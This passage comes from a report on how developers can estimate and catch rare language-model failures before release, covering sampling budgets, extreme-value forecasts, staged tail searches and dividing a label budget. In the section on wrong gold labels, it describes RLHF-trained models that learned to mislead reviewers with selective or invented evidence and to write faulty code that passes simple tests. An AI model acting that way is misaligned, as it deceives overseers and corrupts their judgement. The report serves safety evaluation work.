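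Their calculation of the rarest new failure they could expect to find is stricter than the 3/n rule. They assume that an audit recognises a new kind of failure only if it appears at least ten times, and they divide the 5% risk of a miss among up to ten new kinds. Each kind must then appear about 20 times on average. In 700,000 answers, that is a rate of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000, compared with one in 233,000 under the 3/n rule.

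Physicians would need about 117,000 hours to check 700,000 answers at ten minutes each. Only a model can label at this scale, so its errors affect the results. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and reserves deliberate attempts to provoke failures for severe problems rarer than that.

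### Forecasting from the worst cases

A developer may be able to forecast a failure from prompts that come close to causing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this using a prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts usually looks safe when tested once, but its elicitation probability still distinguishes it from a prompt that almost never produces one.

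They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores from the evaluation and plot each against the logarithm of S, the fraction of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line:

log S = a · score + b.

The worst of n prompts should have S near 1/n. Extending the line to that point gives a forecast score of −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

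For example, suppose that in 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1% (10⁻³) and one in 1,000 has at least 1% (10⁻²). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. On a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third of its current size with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Basis |
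|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some forecasts were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% when they fitted a bell curve to all the scores. These tests mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

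The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the evaluation contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how the second assumption can fail. In one experiment, 0.32% of prompts were unusually effective attacks. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of missing them all, while 891 prompts in deployment have a 94% chance of including at least one. When the sample misses them, the line describes only ordinary prompts and the forecast is too low.

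They also tested real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had drawn their evaluation and deployment prompts from the same generator, which probably made their task easier. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen prompts, but the prompts were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, split at random, so nearly every question would have appeared on both sides of the split.

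Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. Fine-tuning for this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in their main language-model experiment. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, so a developer should also check the model with measurements not used in training.

Another approach is to search for rare failures in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) sample prompts, keep the most severe fraction, generate similar prompts that are at least as severe, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth three times, and 40% of the last group crosses the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04%. Deliberate attacks also find severe failures, but they don't give this probability. The estimate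 applies to an artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say it does not measure how often failures will occur in real use.

These methods need few prompts but can use an enormous number of labels. Estimating an elicitation probability for 1,000 prompts from 100 answers each takes 100,000 judgements. Jones and colleagues could use a keyword search or the model's own probabilities, and Eshra and colleagues measured the length and repetitiveness of answers. A developer whose failures only a physician can recognise cannot use automatic checks like these. Overshooting, as in the earlier search for the peak, can make a rare hack common enough to find with a few labels, but the hack's rate in the overshot model is not its rate in the model that the developer will release.

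### When the gold label is wrong

All of this assumes that reviewers can recognise a failure. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. The models were trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions about long passages or write programs, with a proxy for human approval as the reward. Reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more when they were right. The correct labels came from panels of people without time limits for the answers, and from full test suites for the programs.

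Training made the answers more convincing without making them much more accurate. With a reward model trained on general user preferences, approval of answers to reading questions rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Reviewers accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. The models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests reviewers tended to try.

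Reviewers like these could miss overoptimisation. Suppose they approve every correct answer and accept wrong ones at the two rates above, and training lowers the share of correct answers from 50% to 40%. Approval then rises from 73% to 82%. With 100 labels at each checkpoint, this false improvement is 1.5 standard errors, which a careful developer would not trust. With 1,000 labels at each, it is 4.7 standard errors, and the developer would confidently conclude that training had improved the model.

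The problem persists in later models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people judged correct were wrong, in a task where the AI was right half the time. That share was very high when explanations argued only for the answer, and lowest when they gave the case for and against it. A developer should therefore be wary of showing reviewers only the model's defence of its own work, and should give them the source material to check against.

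Some of the budget can go to checking the labels themselves. Three reviewers could each spend half an hour on each of 20 outputs that a single reviewer had approved, for a total of 30 hours. If a tenth of approved outputs are wrong, there is an 88% chance that the 20 include at least one wrong output. Planting outputs with known errors uses less of the budget and gives an estimate of s, the share of failures that reviewers recognise. That estimate may be too high, because training can produce errors that are harder to spot than the ones a developer thinks of planting.

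### Dividing the budget

If a developer has 1,000 gold labels to use before a release, one defensible plan is to use 600 where failure is likely, 300 on a random sample of ordinary use, and 100 on an open-ended search by experts.

The random share is the easiest to size, because the 3/n rule gives it directly. A developer that can tolerate an undetected failure rate of 1% needs 300 labels, and a limit of 0.5% needs 600. The tolerable rate is a judgement that depends on how much harm one failure does. The random labels do the same job as the sampling floors described earlier. They should come from recent real conversations, since the replay experiments suggest that representative prompts predict changes in behaviour better than prompts chosen for past failures. The developer should fix the number of random labels before looking at any results, or targeted work will tend to use them up.

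The case for targeting is stronger, because several experiments found more hacks per label in the outputs that optimisation favours. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) adds evidence from mathematics problems. If a model solves a problem with probability α, and an automatic checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ε, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

If 5% of wrong answers are accepted (ε = 5%), about 5% of accepted answers are wrong when the model solves the problem half the time, and 83% are wrong when it solves it once in 100 attempts. Human experts found the same trend. The share of accepted answers they judged wrong rose from 28% to 35% to 49% as the model needed more attempts to get an accepted answer. Language model judges underestimated the errors.

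For an update like GPT-4o's, the developer could collect gold labels for the answers whose total reward rose most when it added the new signal. These labels would show what the signal rewarded. This is an inference from the incident, and no published experiment has tested it.

The evidence is thinnest for the open-ended share. In the GPT-4o case, people talking freely with the model noticed something that the formal evaluations missed, but they could not say exactly what it was. One incident can't show how often such a search succeeds or how many hours it needs. At ten minutes a label, the time needed for 100 labels is about 17 hours, enough for two experts to each spend a day following their own suspicions instead. Their findings can't be used to estimate a failure rate, so the developer should turn each one into a specific question for reviewers to answer on the random sample.

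No experiment has compared this 600/300/100 split with others, and the proportions should change with circumstances. A developer using a new reward signal knows less about where failures will occur, so the experts' share should be larger. If the random sample reveals a failure that none of the targeted labels were meant to detect, some of the next release's targeted labels should be used to check for it.

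The developer should also decide beforehand what finding would delay the release. One severe fabrication in a clinical note might be enough, while a vague complaint about tone might call for another 50 labels on the conversations that prompted it. OpenAI knew of its testers' doubts before the release but had no such rule for acting on them.
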